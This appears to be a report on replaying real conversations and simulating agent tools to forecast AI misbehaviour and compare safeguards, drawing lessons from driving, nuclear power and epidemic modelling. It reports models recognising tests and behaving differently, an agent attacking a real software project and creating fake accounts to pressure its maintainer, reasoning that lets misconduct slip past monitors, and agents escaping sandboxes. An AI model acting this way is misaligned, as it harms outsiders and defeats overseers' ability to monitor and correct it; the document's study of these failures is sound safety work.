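An outside auditor has no access to those conversations. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Replay identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A regulator could use this for rough screening but would struggle to tell two similar options apart.

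### Simulating an agent's tools

Sessions with coding agents are harder to replay than chatbot conversations. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over the network, and each result affects what it does next. The files and services have usually changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

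Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on sessions from a sample of about 120,000 in which OpenAI's own staff had used its coding agent, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- a record of the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any breakdowns;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands that needed no outside connection;
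- a searchable collection of past tool calls and the responses to them;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

To test realism, a GPT-5.4 model compared two versions of the end of a session, one real and one simulated, and picked the one it judged real. If the two were impossible to tell apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four.

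A result near 50% could also mean that the judge was poor at the task. The researchers guarded against this by improving both the judge's and the simulator's instructions over eight rounds. They also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. This is better evidence for a developer than the judge's result, because a session can look realistic and still lead the agent to behave differently. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

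OpenAI has continued to use such replays when releasing models. In one replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of its models.

### From models to safeguards

Williams and colleagues compared models, not safeguards, so their results don't show that replay can be used to predict which of two safeguards will prevent more harm. The method could be adapted to do this by keeping the model and the conversations fixed and changing only the safeguard.

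Suppose the named event is "the model writes a disallowed reply". A company can afford either an upstream control, a new standing instruction to the model, or a downstream mitigation, a filter that blocks such replies before the user sees them. It replays 200,000 conversations with no new safeguard and gets 80 disallowed replies, then tests both options on the same conversations. The results are invented:

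| What happens to the 80 disallowed replies | Number |
|---|---|
| Either safeguard would stop it | 35 |
| Only the filter would stop it | 15 |
| Only the instruction would stop it | 9 |
| Neither would stop it | 21 |

The filter leaves 30 disallowed replies and the instruction leaves 36. Only the 24 conversations in which the options differ affect the comparison, so the standard error of the gap is √24, or about 5. If the company had tested each option on its own random sample, the standard error would have been √(30 + 36), or about 8. A gap of 6 is too small to be sure of either way, but if the company tested both options on the same conversations, it would need only about 530,000 for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

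The table also shows that 21 bad replies would get past the two safeguards used together. The company should also count the harmless replies that each option blocks.

The saving is larger for filters than for instructions because two filters can judge the same replies. An instruction makes the model write a new reply, which may differ by chance even if the instruction has no effect. The company can measure that chance variation by replaying the conversations twice with no safeguard.

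Replay also makes it easier to tell whether a safeguard works, because the conversations are the same with and without it. A company that instead adds a filter in March and sees fewer bad replies in April can't easily tell whether the filter was the reason, because misbehaviour varies so much from week to week.

The nearest real case is a test that OpenAI ran on a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI had paused internal use of the model because it misbehaved, and had added a monitoring system and other safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than were caught the first time, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

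OpenAI gives no rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the improvement was. The test also favours the new safeguards, because the company had designed them in response to this kind of misbehaviour. The sessions were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. The model also didn't always repeat its misbehaviour in the replay, so a fair comparison would need several replays of each session with both the old and new safeguards.

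A realistic environment seems to matter when testing safeguards, as it does when testing models. In research from October 2026, simulations built for a specific deployment predicted monitors' performance with an error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for tests in a different environment.

### Users who react to the safeguard

In a replay, the user's messages are already written. A real person who encounters a new safeguard may rephrase the request, give up or go to another company's assistant, and a replay that stops after one reply shows none of this.

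In the invented example, the filter blocks 50 of the 80 disallowed replies and the instruction prevents 44. Suppose the filter shows a blunt error message, and 20 of the 50 blocked users reword their request until they get what they wanted. The instruction makes the model explain itself and offer something safer, and only 4 of the 44 users do the same. The filter then leaves 50 users with a disallowed reply and the instruction leaves 40, so the filter is the worse option even though it came first in the replay.

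Williams and colleagues tried simulating more than one turn in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is weak evidence that one turn is enough for comparing safeguards. Users probably react in much the same way to two versions of ChatGPT, but they react differently to a refusal than to an answer. The company would also need a simulated user to continue the conversation after a refusal, and that user would probably be more patient than a real one. Deliberate misusers are even harder to simulate, because they look for whatever the safeguard fails to cover.

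Replaying recorded conversations can also underrate safeguards that act early. Suppose a user spends ten messages leading the model towards a dangerous answer. If the replay starts at the tenth message, the first nine are fixed, so the test misses the benefit of a safeguard that would have ended the conversation at the third. Account bans raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a banned user's later conversations would never have taken place.

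When an agent's session is replayed, the original record is most useful if the agent repeats its original actions. If a safeguard blocks one of them, the agent has to try something else, and the simulator has to generate responses to commands that have no recorded output. The simulation is therefore likely to be least reliable just after a safeguard intervenes, when the company most needs to know what the agent would do next.

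### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a replay of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

Suppose a new model fails in one of every 10 million conversations. A developer who replays one million conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Yet a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about ten failures a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one before release, the developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations.

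A replay that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If 1 million replayed conversations contain none, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

Comparing safeguards requires much more data than spotting a failure. Suppose a company tests each option on a separate sample and wants to show that a safeguard halves the failure rate, with a difference of twice its standard error. It needs about 24 failures in the sample without the safeguard. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that means about 240 million conversations for each option. Testing every option on the same conversations would reduce the number, but not enough to make the comparison practical for most companies.

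Finding an unknown kind of failure is harder than counting a known one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. But calculator hacking was relatively common, so this is weak evidence that the audit would detect rarer behaviours.

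A developer can find rarer failures by replaying mostly risky conversations and adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for that choice. Suppose that a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and that 90% of failures occur in the 1% of conversations about computer security. The failure then occurs about 9 times per million security conversations, so replaying 1 million of these would probably produce several failures. The developer multiplies the rate it finds by 1% to get that topic's contribution to the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach as future work. It works only if the developer knows which kinds of conversation are risky, and it can't reveal a failure that arises only when people use a new ability that no past conversation called for.

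OpenAI therefore presents replay as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests. Those tests can produce rare failures on demand, but models can often recognize them as tests, a problem replay was partly designed to avoid.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it by giving transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asking it whether each came from a test or real use.

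| Source of the transcript | Share labelled as a test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 98.9–100% |
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | About 5.1% |

The ordinary tests included public and private tests of both ability and conduct. The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it judged to be tests were probably informal tests, in which users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

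A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it while working. In two groups of tests of good conduct, GPT-5.2 described the situation as a test in its written reasoning in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. This is strong evidence that replay reduces the problem for chat, at least for a model of GPT-5.2's ability.

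Evaluation awareness can distort a comparison of safeguards even if the safeguards work as planned. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 75% of the test tasks, the measured rate is 1%. A safeguard that prevents half of the violations will then appear to prevent 5 violations per thousand tasks, when it would prevent 20 in real work. The company will undervalue every safeguard by the same factor, which won't change their ranking but could persuade it that none is worth adopting.

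The ranking changes if some options are easier to recognise as tests than others. Suppose the company tests a new monitor by planting an obviously fake password file, and the agent now recognises the test 95% of the time. The measured violation rate falls to 0.2%, and the monitor will seem to have prevented four-fifths of the violations even if it does nothing. The company could detect this by running the same test with the file in place and the monitor switched off.

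Evaluation awareness appears to be a growing problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra did.

A model may also believe its surroundings are fake without thinking anyone is testing its behavior. This could make it behave worse than usual, because an attack on an imaginary person harms nobody. A test can therefore make a model look either better or worse behaved than it usually is, depending on what the model has noticed.

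### Replays of an attack on a real person

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a test while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was measuring how well it could break into a simulated computer network. UK AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of the safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

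In the worst run, the AI system tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The institute then replayed the run to find out why the system had acted this way.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from a summary of the work so far, the kind an agent uses to continue when a task outgrows its context window. They stopped the run just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A language model with no internet access simulated the tools' responses, so the replays couldn't hurt anyone.

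The edits added as many as 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. This in effect tests a safeguard, because giving the model accurate information is an upstream control if the named event is "the model attacks the maintainer". Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays with the full set of clarifications.

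The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. This explicit prohibition had far more effect than the facts, which should have been enough on their own. With so few replays, the true failure rate of the two measures together could be between about 3% and 31%, which is too high to rely on them with an agent that can reach real people. The prohibition was in the summary, and it might have more effect in the instructions at the start of a task, where a company would normally put it.

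Another possible safeguard is to stop the agent and ask it whether its next step would do harm. The replays suggest that this could help even when the agent's conduct doesn't change. With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but continued the attack when left to its task. With fewer clarifications, its answers were usually wrong, and the real run included no clarifications. It often cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files.

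That kind of reasoning can also mislead monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A simulated test can't easily measure this weakness. When an agent in a simulation writes that its target isn't real, it is correct, and a monitor that accepts the explanation has arguably made no mistake, even though the same monitor would let a real attack through.

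The attack rate depended heavily on the set-up. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports the result of Anthropic's own replays. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran Mythos 5 through 100 similar invented scenarios.

| Test of Mythos 5 | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original runs, on the real internet | Any unapproved action that affected real people or organisations | 21% |
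| Invented scenarios | An attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| Anthropic's replays, from one point in the worst run | Starting the attack on the project | 83% |
| AISI's replays, from just before the code submission, with 16 clarifications | Continuing the attack | 100% |

The four tests differ in several ways, but part of the pattern is what we would expect from an event chain. A replay that starts late in a run measures the chance of the last step given that all the earlier ones have happened, so it is a good way to test a safeguard on that step. It can't show the value of a safeguard that would have kept the agent from looking for outsiders to attack, and its rates don't forecast how often such attacks will occur.

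Seven other models were also tested in the invented scenarios. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and the rest tried in 0% to 8%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. If someone removed those obstacles because of GPT-5.5's score, for example by loosening the sandbox, the model might start trying to deliver malicious code.

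Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is due to evaluation awareness. A company that tested a new safeguard and a new model together would have the same problem, so it should change one at a time and check the agent's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test.

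In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools' responses were made up, so its attacks may instead overstate what it would do on the real internet. The researchers left it out of their main replay results for this reason. The 89% figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's 49.5%, because the researchers used a different simulator. But the judge in OpenAI's test was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model may be harder to fool.

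Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour because the model said its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 also said that a real person was simulated, and OpenAI has found models expressing such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. People testing safeguards therefore have reason to investigate any failure in a simulated environment, whatever the model believed, and to put less trust in a success, particularly if the model's reasoning shows that it had guessed the test's purpose.

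## How such simulations have fared in driving, nuclear power and epidemics

OpenAI could check its replay forecasts soon after each release because the misbehaviour it counted was common. Predictions about disasters take much longer to check. Engineers and epidemiologists have simulated car crashes, reactor meltdowns and epidemics for decades, and some of their predictions are now old enough to compare with what happened.

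### Driving

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with 107 such crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and could simulate 72 of them. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police records without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers replaced one driver at a time with the software, ran every case five times and kept the worst result.

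In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move, such as running a red light, had led to the collision. It avoided every collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it avoided 32 collisions and made 4 less severe. The remaining 3 were unchanged, and in each of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

If the named event in these simulations is "the car has to brake hard or swerve to avoid a collision", careful driving is an upstream control and the emergency manoeuvre is a downstream mitigation. Careful driving alone was enough to avoid a collision in 72 of the 91 simulations. Emergency manoeuvres avoided another 12 collisions and made 4 less severe.

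By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly all of them after that study. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out to about 3 crashes instead of 58. In simulation, the software avoided 84 of 91 collisions, or 92%.

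The two figures are close, and both compare Waymo's software with local human drivers on ordinary streets, but they measure different things. The 92% is a share of fatal crashes that people had already had, while the 95% compares crashes per mile and includes any that the software causes. The simulation tested one version of the software in one suburb, and the road figure combines every version across five areas. Waymo doesn't yet publish a comparison for deaths alone because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful one.

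A breakdown by type of crash gives a better test. The simulated percentages below are hand counts from the published cases.

| Type of crash | Drivers replaced in simulation | Collisions avoided in simulation | Reduction in injury crashes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 57 | 93% | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 16 | 100% | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 6 | 100% | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 4 | 100% | 86% |
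| Front-to-rear | 5 | 40% | 48% |

Most of these samples are tiny, so some of the figures must be close by luck. But front-to-rear crashes come last in both columns because a car waiting at a red light can do very little about the one behind it, and that is true whatever the sample size. These crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. This doesn't mean Waymo's cars have more of them per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a crash type's share shrinks when its rate falls by more than the total rate. The rate of front-to-rear crashes fell by less than the total, so their share rose.

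The simulation couldn't include crashes that only a computer would cause, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, because all its cases began with human drivers. This was a large gap, since the simulation couldn't show whether such crashes would cancel the benefit. The road record suggests that they have been too rare to do so.

The simulation also favored the software because it compared it with drivers who had just failed to avoid a collision. Waymo later ran similar simulations with an imaginary driver who is always sober and watching the road. In 16 dangerous situations, the software prevented 12 collisions and the imaginary driver prevented 10. Much of the software's benefit therefore came from paying attention, which other safeguards might also achieve. A company that tests a new monitor only on incidents its old one missed will overrate the new one in the same way.

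### Nuclear power

If the named event is a reactor core melting, emergency cooling and backup power are upstream controls. The containment building, which keeps radioactive material in, is a downstream mitigation.

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, built event trees and fault trees for two American plants. It combined these with failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts to estimate that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of a reactor's operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly that long in total, so if the estimate held for all of them, about one meltdown would be expected by now.

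The number of accidents depends on what counts as one. The last column of this table was calculated by hand, assuming the accidents are independent.

| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors whose cores melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
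| Those five, plus partial melting in early and experimental reactors | About 12 | 1 in 1,700 | Practically zero |

Three accidents are weak evidence that the estimate was too low. Five independent meltdowns would be strong evidence, but three of the five followed a single tsunami at Fukushima, a common-cause failure. Defenders of the estimate can also exclude Chernobyl, because its design was very different from the plants in the study. The remaining two accidents fit the prediction fairly well. Critics can reply that operators and regulators used such numbers to reassure the public about nuclear power in general, so every melted core should count.

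More operating experience won't establish whether newer reactors are as safe as their designers claim. Designers often claim a rate of less than one meltdown per million reactor-years. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the world's 440 or so reactors would have to run for about 6,800 years without a meltdown.

The errors had several causes. Japanese utilities' risk models mainly covered faults inside the plant and included little about tsunamis. More accurate failure rates for pumps could not have fixed this gap in the models' structure. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse.

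The study was more useful as a guide to weak points. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the analysts found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. The Three Mile Island accident combined all three. About six months before the accident, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that it thought the analysts had greatly understated the uncertainty. The panel still recommended that regulators use the method more.

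Risk models also drew attention to station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. In 1988, the commission required American plants to show that they could withstand a blackout for a set time. The cores at Fukushima melted after a station blackout, so the models had identified a real weakness, even though nobody could reliably estimate how often it would cause an accident.

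This gives some support for using event chains to look for neglected weaknesses, but less for using them to choose between two safeguards whose estimated benefits are close. An error of a factor of three or five in the estimated frequency of meltdowns doesn't matter to an engineer who has just found that one flooded room would disable every backup generator, but it could easily matter to someone deciding whether to buy a second generator or a stronger containment building.

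### Epidemics

If the named event is a person becoming infected, school closures and social distancing are upstream controls and hospital treatment is a downstream mitigation. The two interact because the number of infections affects whether an intensive care bed is available for a patient who needs one.

CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, simulates millions of people in homes, schools and workplaces. Its results helped persuade the British government to try to suppress COVID-19 in March 2020. Researchers who later tested the code found 940 inputs. With advice from the developers, they varied 60 of these and kept the 19 that mattered most. Three of the 19 accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before sick people isolate.

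The researchers ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, varying the 19 inputs within plausible ranges. In relative terms, the predictions were two to three times as spread out as the inputs. Imperial's original figure for the first scenario was 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The average of the new runs was nearly twice that, and unlikely but possible combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many deaths. In the second scenario, the standard forecast reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible inputs reached that number in less than 200.

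The actual number of deaths was higher than the model's range for most of the period the researchers could check. More than 40,000 people in the UK had died of Covid-19 by the end of August 2020. Imperial had not claimed that its scenarios would match deaths in the coming months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

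The main reason for the gap was the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, found that the code would have forecast deaths well with a value of about 3.5. Imperial's scenarios used 2.0 to 2.6. The difference compounds with each round of infection. In the fifth round, after roughly a month, one initial case leads to about 80 new cases if the number is 2.4 and about 525 if it is 3.5.

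We can't tell from the uncertainty study whether the ranking of interventions still held, because both of its scenarios used the same four measures. The scenarios differed in the reproduction number and in how full intensive care had to be before schools closed. Rice and colleagues did compare different measures, and found that the ranking depended on the goal. In the model, adding school closures to isolation of the sick, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70 reduced the demand for intensive care while the closures lasted, but increased total deaths. More young people remained susceptible, so infection returned when the measures ended and then spread to older people.

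That result assumed no vaccine. Vaccination began in December 2020, so some of the deaths that closures postponed may never have happened. No country's epidemic can be rerun with schools open, so the best available check is another model. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* fits one to data from 74 countries up to 2022 and estimates what would have happened if schools had stayed open. Its median estimates of the effect of closures range from 73% fewer deaths in Thailand to 7% more in the UK. The same safeguard can apparently help in one place and do slight harm in another, so copying another company's ranking of safeguards is risky.

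Other epidemic models have agreed much more on rankings than on numbers. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* describes this pattern for Ebola and for foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, found the same pattern when 16 groups used 17 models to compare ways of reopening workplaces in an American county of 100,000 people.

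| Policy over six months | Reduction in infections, compared with opening at once | Days closed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 82% | 184 |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of their peak | 66% | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% | 96 |

The models' estimates of how many people would be infected varied widely, but all of them ranked immediate opening worst for infections. Shea and colleagues had not expected such agreement. The agreement may be less impressive than it seems, because each policy in the table is generally stricter than the one below it and the study stopped after six months. A policy that only postponed infections beyond that date would be counted as having prevented them. Over the 800 days that Rice and colleagues simulated, stricter policies sometimes led to more deaths.

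Shea and colleagues could check their predictions for only one policy, keeping stay-at-home orders in place. In 84 counties that did this and were about the size of the simulated county, the median number of deaths was 48, compared with a prediction of 73. The middle half of the predictions ran from 12 to 228, so an error of this size is unsurprising. Nobody has checked the predictions for the other policies, or the ranking of the policies, against real counties.

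The same study shows that an upstream control can determine whether a downstream one works. In a county with 200 hospital beds, the median peak in demand was similar whether the county stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak, so comparing averages would have missed the difference in risk. The chance of running out of beds was 11% if the county stayed closed and 34% if it reopened.

Treatments were easier to test than school closures. RECOVERY, a British trial, gave randomly chosen patients the steroid dexamethasone and found by June 2020 that it cut deaths among those on ventilators by about a third. Forecasts made in March could not have included this result. A company comparing AI safeguards may similarly be able to test some options directly but only model others.

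### Small incidents as evidence about large ones

All three fields could learn from frequent minor events. Waymo has data on about 180 injury crashes, epidemiologists get new case numbers every day, and nuclear engineers have thousands of records of pumps that failed to start. Since 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also studied real faults that could have led to a meltdown, known as precursors, and estimated how likely each was to do so. Analysts can use these estimates to calculate a meltdown rate without waiting for a meltdown. For example, if a fleet of 100 reactors has ten such faults a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a meltdown, the expected rate is one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years.

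An AI company could do the same with agents that complete the first steps of a chain. If 50 agents a year escape a sandbox and staff catch them all, the company has no serious incidents to count, but it could replay each case from the moment of escape to estimate how often the agent would have gone on to do damage.

Small incidents can still be a poor guide to the size of a safeguard's effect on large ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an early comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers but 80% fewer injury crashes. In the latest data, the reduction is 82% for all injury crashes and 95% for serious ones. In both cases, the figure for the broader group of crashes understated the benefit for the more severe ones. With AI, small incidents could instead overstate the benefit, since a monitor that catches careless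 mistakes may be much worse at catching an agent that hides what it is doing.

The records also have to reach the people who need them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut off emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. The operators at Three Mile Island never got a clear warning about the incident, and 18 months later they made much the same mistake. Companies that operate driverless cars in the United States must report crashes, including minor ones, to the federal road safety agency, and outsiders can use those reports to reproduce Waymo's comparison. Serious AI incidents are few, and companies disclose only some of them, so an outside analyst often can't tell whether a low count reflects good safeguards or undisclosed incidents.

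### Estimates that expire

Reactor parts change slowly, so a valve's failure rate from ten years ago is usually still a reasonable guide. AI developers replace their models within months, and an estimate of how often the old model escaped or lied may not apply to the new one. In OpenAI's replay study, the real rate of misstated tool results tripled between two releases.

Rare events are very hard to measure when each AI model is in use for only a short time. Suppose a developer has one serious incident every six months and replaces its model just as often. One incident is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per model, so the top of the range is about 220 times the bottom. If the developer pools four models and four incidents, the top is only about nine times the bottom, but the estimate describes an average of four models that it no longer uses. Waymo accepts this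 compromise and pools all its software versions because separate figures for each would be too uncertain.

When a simulation goes out of date, its ranking of safeguards can be wrong as well as its forecast. In the company's three-step chain, tighter isolation left 15 harmful tasks per thousand and better monitoring left 20, so the company bought tighter isolation. Suppose it then switches to a new model that escapes from the old sandbox 30% of the time instead of 10%. The new model has also found ways out that the tighter sandbox doesn't close, so it escapes from that one 25% of the time. If nothing else changes, isolation now leaves 75 harmful tasks per thousand and monitoring leaves 60, which makes monitoring the better choice for the new model.

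Some inputs go out of date faster than others. The chance that an agent escapes depends on the model, so analysts need to measure it again with each release. The time staff take to answer an alarm depends on the company, and may stay the same until the team or the number of alarms changes. Attackers' goals change more slowly than their abilities. Analysts can record what would make each input out of date, then repeat only the measurements that a new release affects.

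An epidemic model can go out of date even when nobody replaces any part of the system it describes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the virus mutated, people changed their behaviour and vaccines arrived. Forecasters coped partly by updating their models often. In the United States, one group of modelling teams produced 13 rounds of projections in little more than a year, and repeated an emergency round on the Omicron variant after just over two weeks. AI companies would need to update their simulations at roughly that pace.

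### Mechanisms and lists of actions

Crash simulations rely largely on physics. Once engineers know the speeds and angles, they can calculate the force of a collision and use data from past crashes to estimate the risk of injury. In all three fields, the weak parts of the models mostly involved human behavior: operators who turned off the cooling, drivers who might have braked, and citizens who might not stay at home. Two of the three most influential inputs in CovidSim described control measures and how people responded to them.

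An AI agent is more like those people than like a pump. No established theory predicts from a model's design when it will attack a stranger's software project. Even a change of wording can have a large effect, as the explicit prohibition did in the Mythos 5 replays. An analyst can measure such effects but has little basis for extending them to a situation nobody has tested. By contrast, an analyst who has measured a car's braking distance at 30 miles an hour can estimate the distance at 40 fairly well.

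A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, so an analyst can list its possible responses, even though they can't list everything it might meet on the road. An analyst can't make such a list for a general-purpose agent with a code interpreter and an internet connection. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face built themselves a message board, which few analysts would have included in an event tree.

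An operator can make an AI agent's possible harms easier to list by limiting what the agent can do. If a shop's customer service agent can only look up an order, issue a refund of up to $100 or pass the customer to a person, its possible harms are nearly as easy to list as the ways a valve can fail. Tight permissions therefore both prevent harm and make the remaining risk easier to model. A simulation that scores each safeguard only by the harm it prevents leaves out the second benefit.

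### What is easier with software

A company can compare safeguards for an AI agent by starting copies of the agent from the same point and changing only the safeguard. Researchers can't melt down many reactors to measure how often the containment building holds, or rerun an epidemic in the same country under a different policy. If an agent escapes a sandbox once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts should produce about ten escapes, enough for a rough estimate of the escape rate. The company also gets a record of every command that led to each escape, while crash investigators often have only skid marks and a police report.

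When test results expire, the damage is smaller for AI than for a reactor, because the company can repeat all the tests when a new model arrives. The tests still have to resemble real work, and a model that recognises them may behave differently. Ten thousand copies of an agent also share the same bad habits, unlike ten thousand human drivers, so a weakness that the tests miss can appear everywhere on the same day.

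The company also can't copy the engineer who has to decide at night whether an alarm is serious. It has no advantage here over a nuclear plant, which puts its operators through regular emergency exercises in a full-size replica of the control room.

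## Choosing when the model may be wrong

A company usually has to choose a safeguard before anyone knows whether its simulation is right. Suppose attackers cause 100 units of harm a year by using a company's AI system to write malicious code. The company can afford one of two safeguards. A filter would block requests for such code, while a response team would find attacks in progress and help the victims stop them. If the named event is "an attacker gets working malicious code", the filter is an upstream control and the response team is a downstream mitigation.

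The filter's value depends on whether attackers adapt by learning to reword their requests. The response team does equally well in both cases, because it looks for the attacks themselves. These are invented figures:

| | Harm if attackers don't adapt | Harm if they adapt |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100 | 100 |
| Filter | 30 | 90 |
| Response team | 55 | 55 |

A simulation in which attackers never adapt would produce only the first column, and the company would buy the filter.

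### How sure the company has to be

Break-even analysis finds the value of an uncertain input at which two options are equally good. If *p* is the chance that attackers don't adapt, the filter's expected harm is

30p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 60p

This equals the response team's 55 when p = 35/60, or about 58%. The filter is better only if *p* is higher than that.

The company therefore only needs enough evidence to place *p* above or below 58%. If one expert estimates 65% and another 95%, both should recommend the filter. If they estimate 40% and 80%, their disagreement is worth investigating because it affects the choice.

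The threshold depends on the other figures. If the response team could cut harm to 45, the filter would need a 75% chance of no adaptation. If rewording only raised the filter's harm to 70, a 38% chance would be enough. But doubling every figure in the table leaves the threshold at 58%, so the company can compare the filter and the response team without knowing how many attacks to expect.

### What it is worth to find out first

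At even odds, the filter's expected harm is 60 and the response team's is 55, so the company should hire the team. If it could learn before choosing whether attackers will adapt, it would buy the filter if they won't and hire the team if they will. Expected harm would then be 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 55 = 42.5, which is 12.5 units below the team's 55. This difference is the value of information, the most the answer could be worth to the company.

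The value is highest, at 14.6, when *p* is at the break-even point. It drops to 3.5 if the company is already 90% sure that attackers won't adapt, because research would then rarely change its decision.

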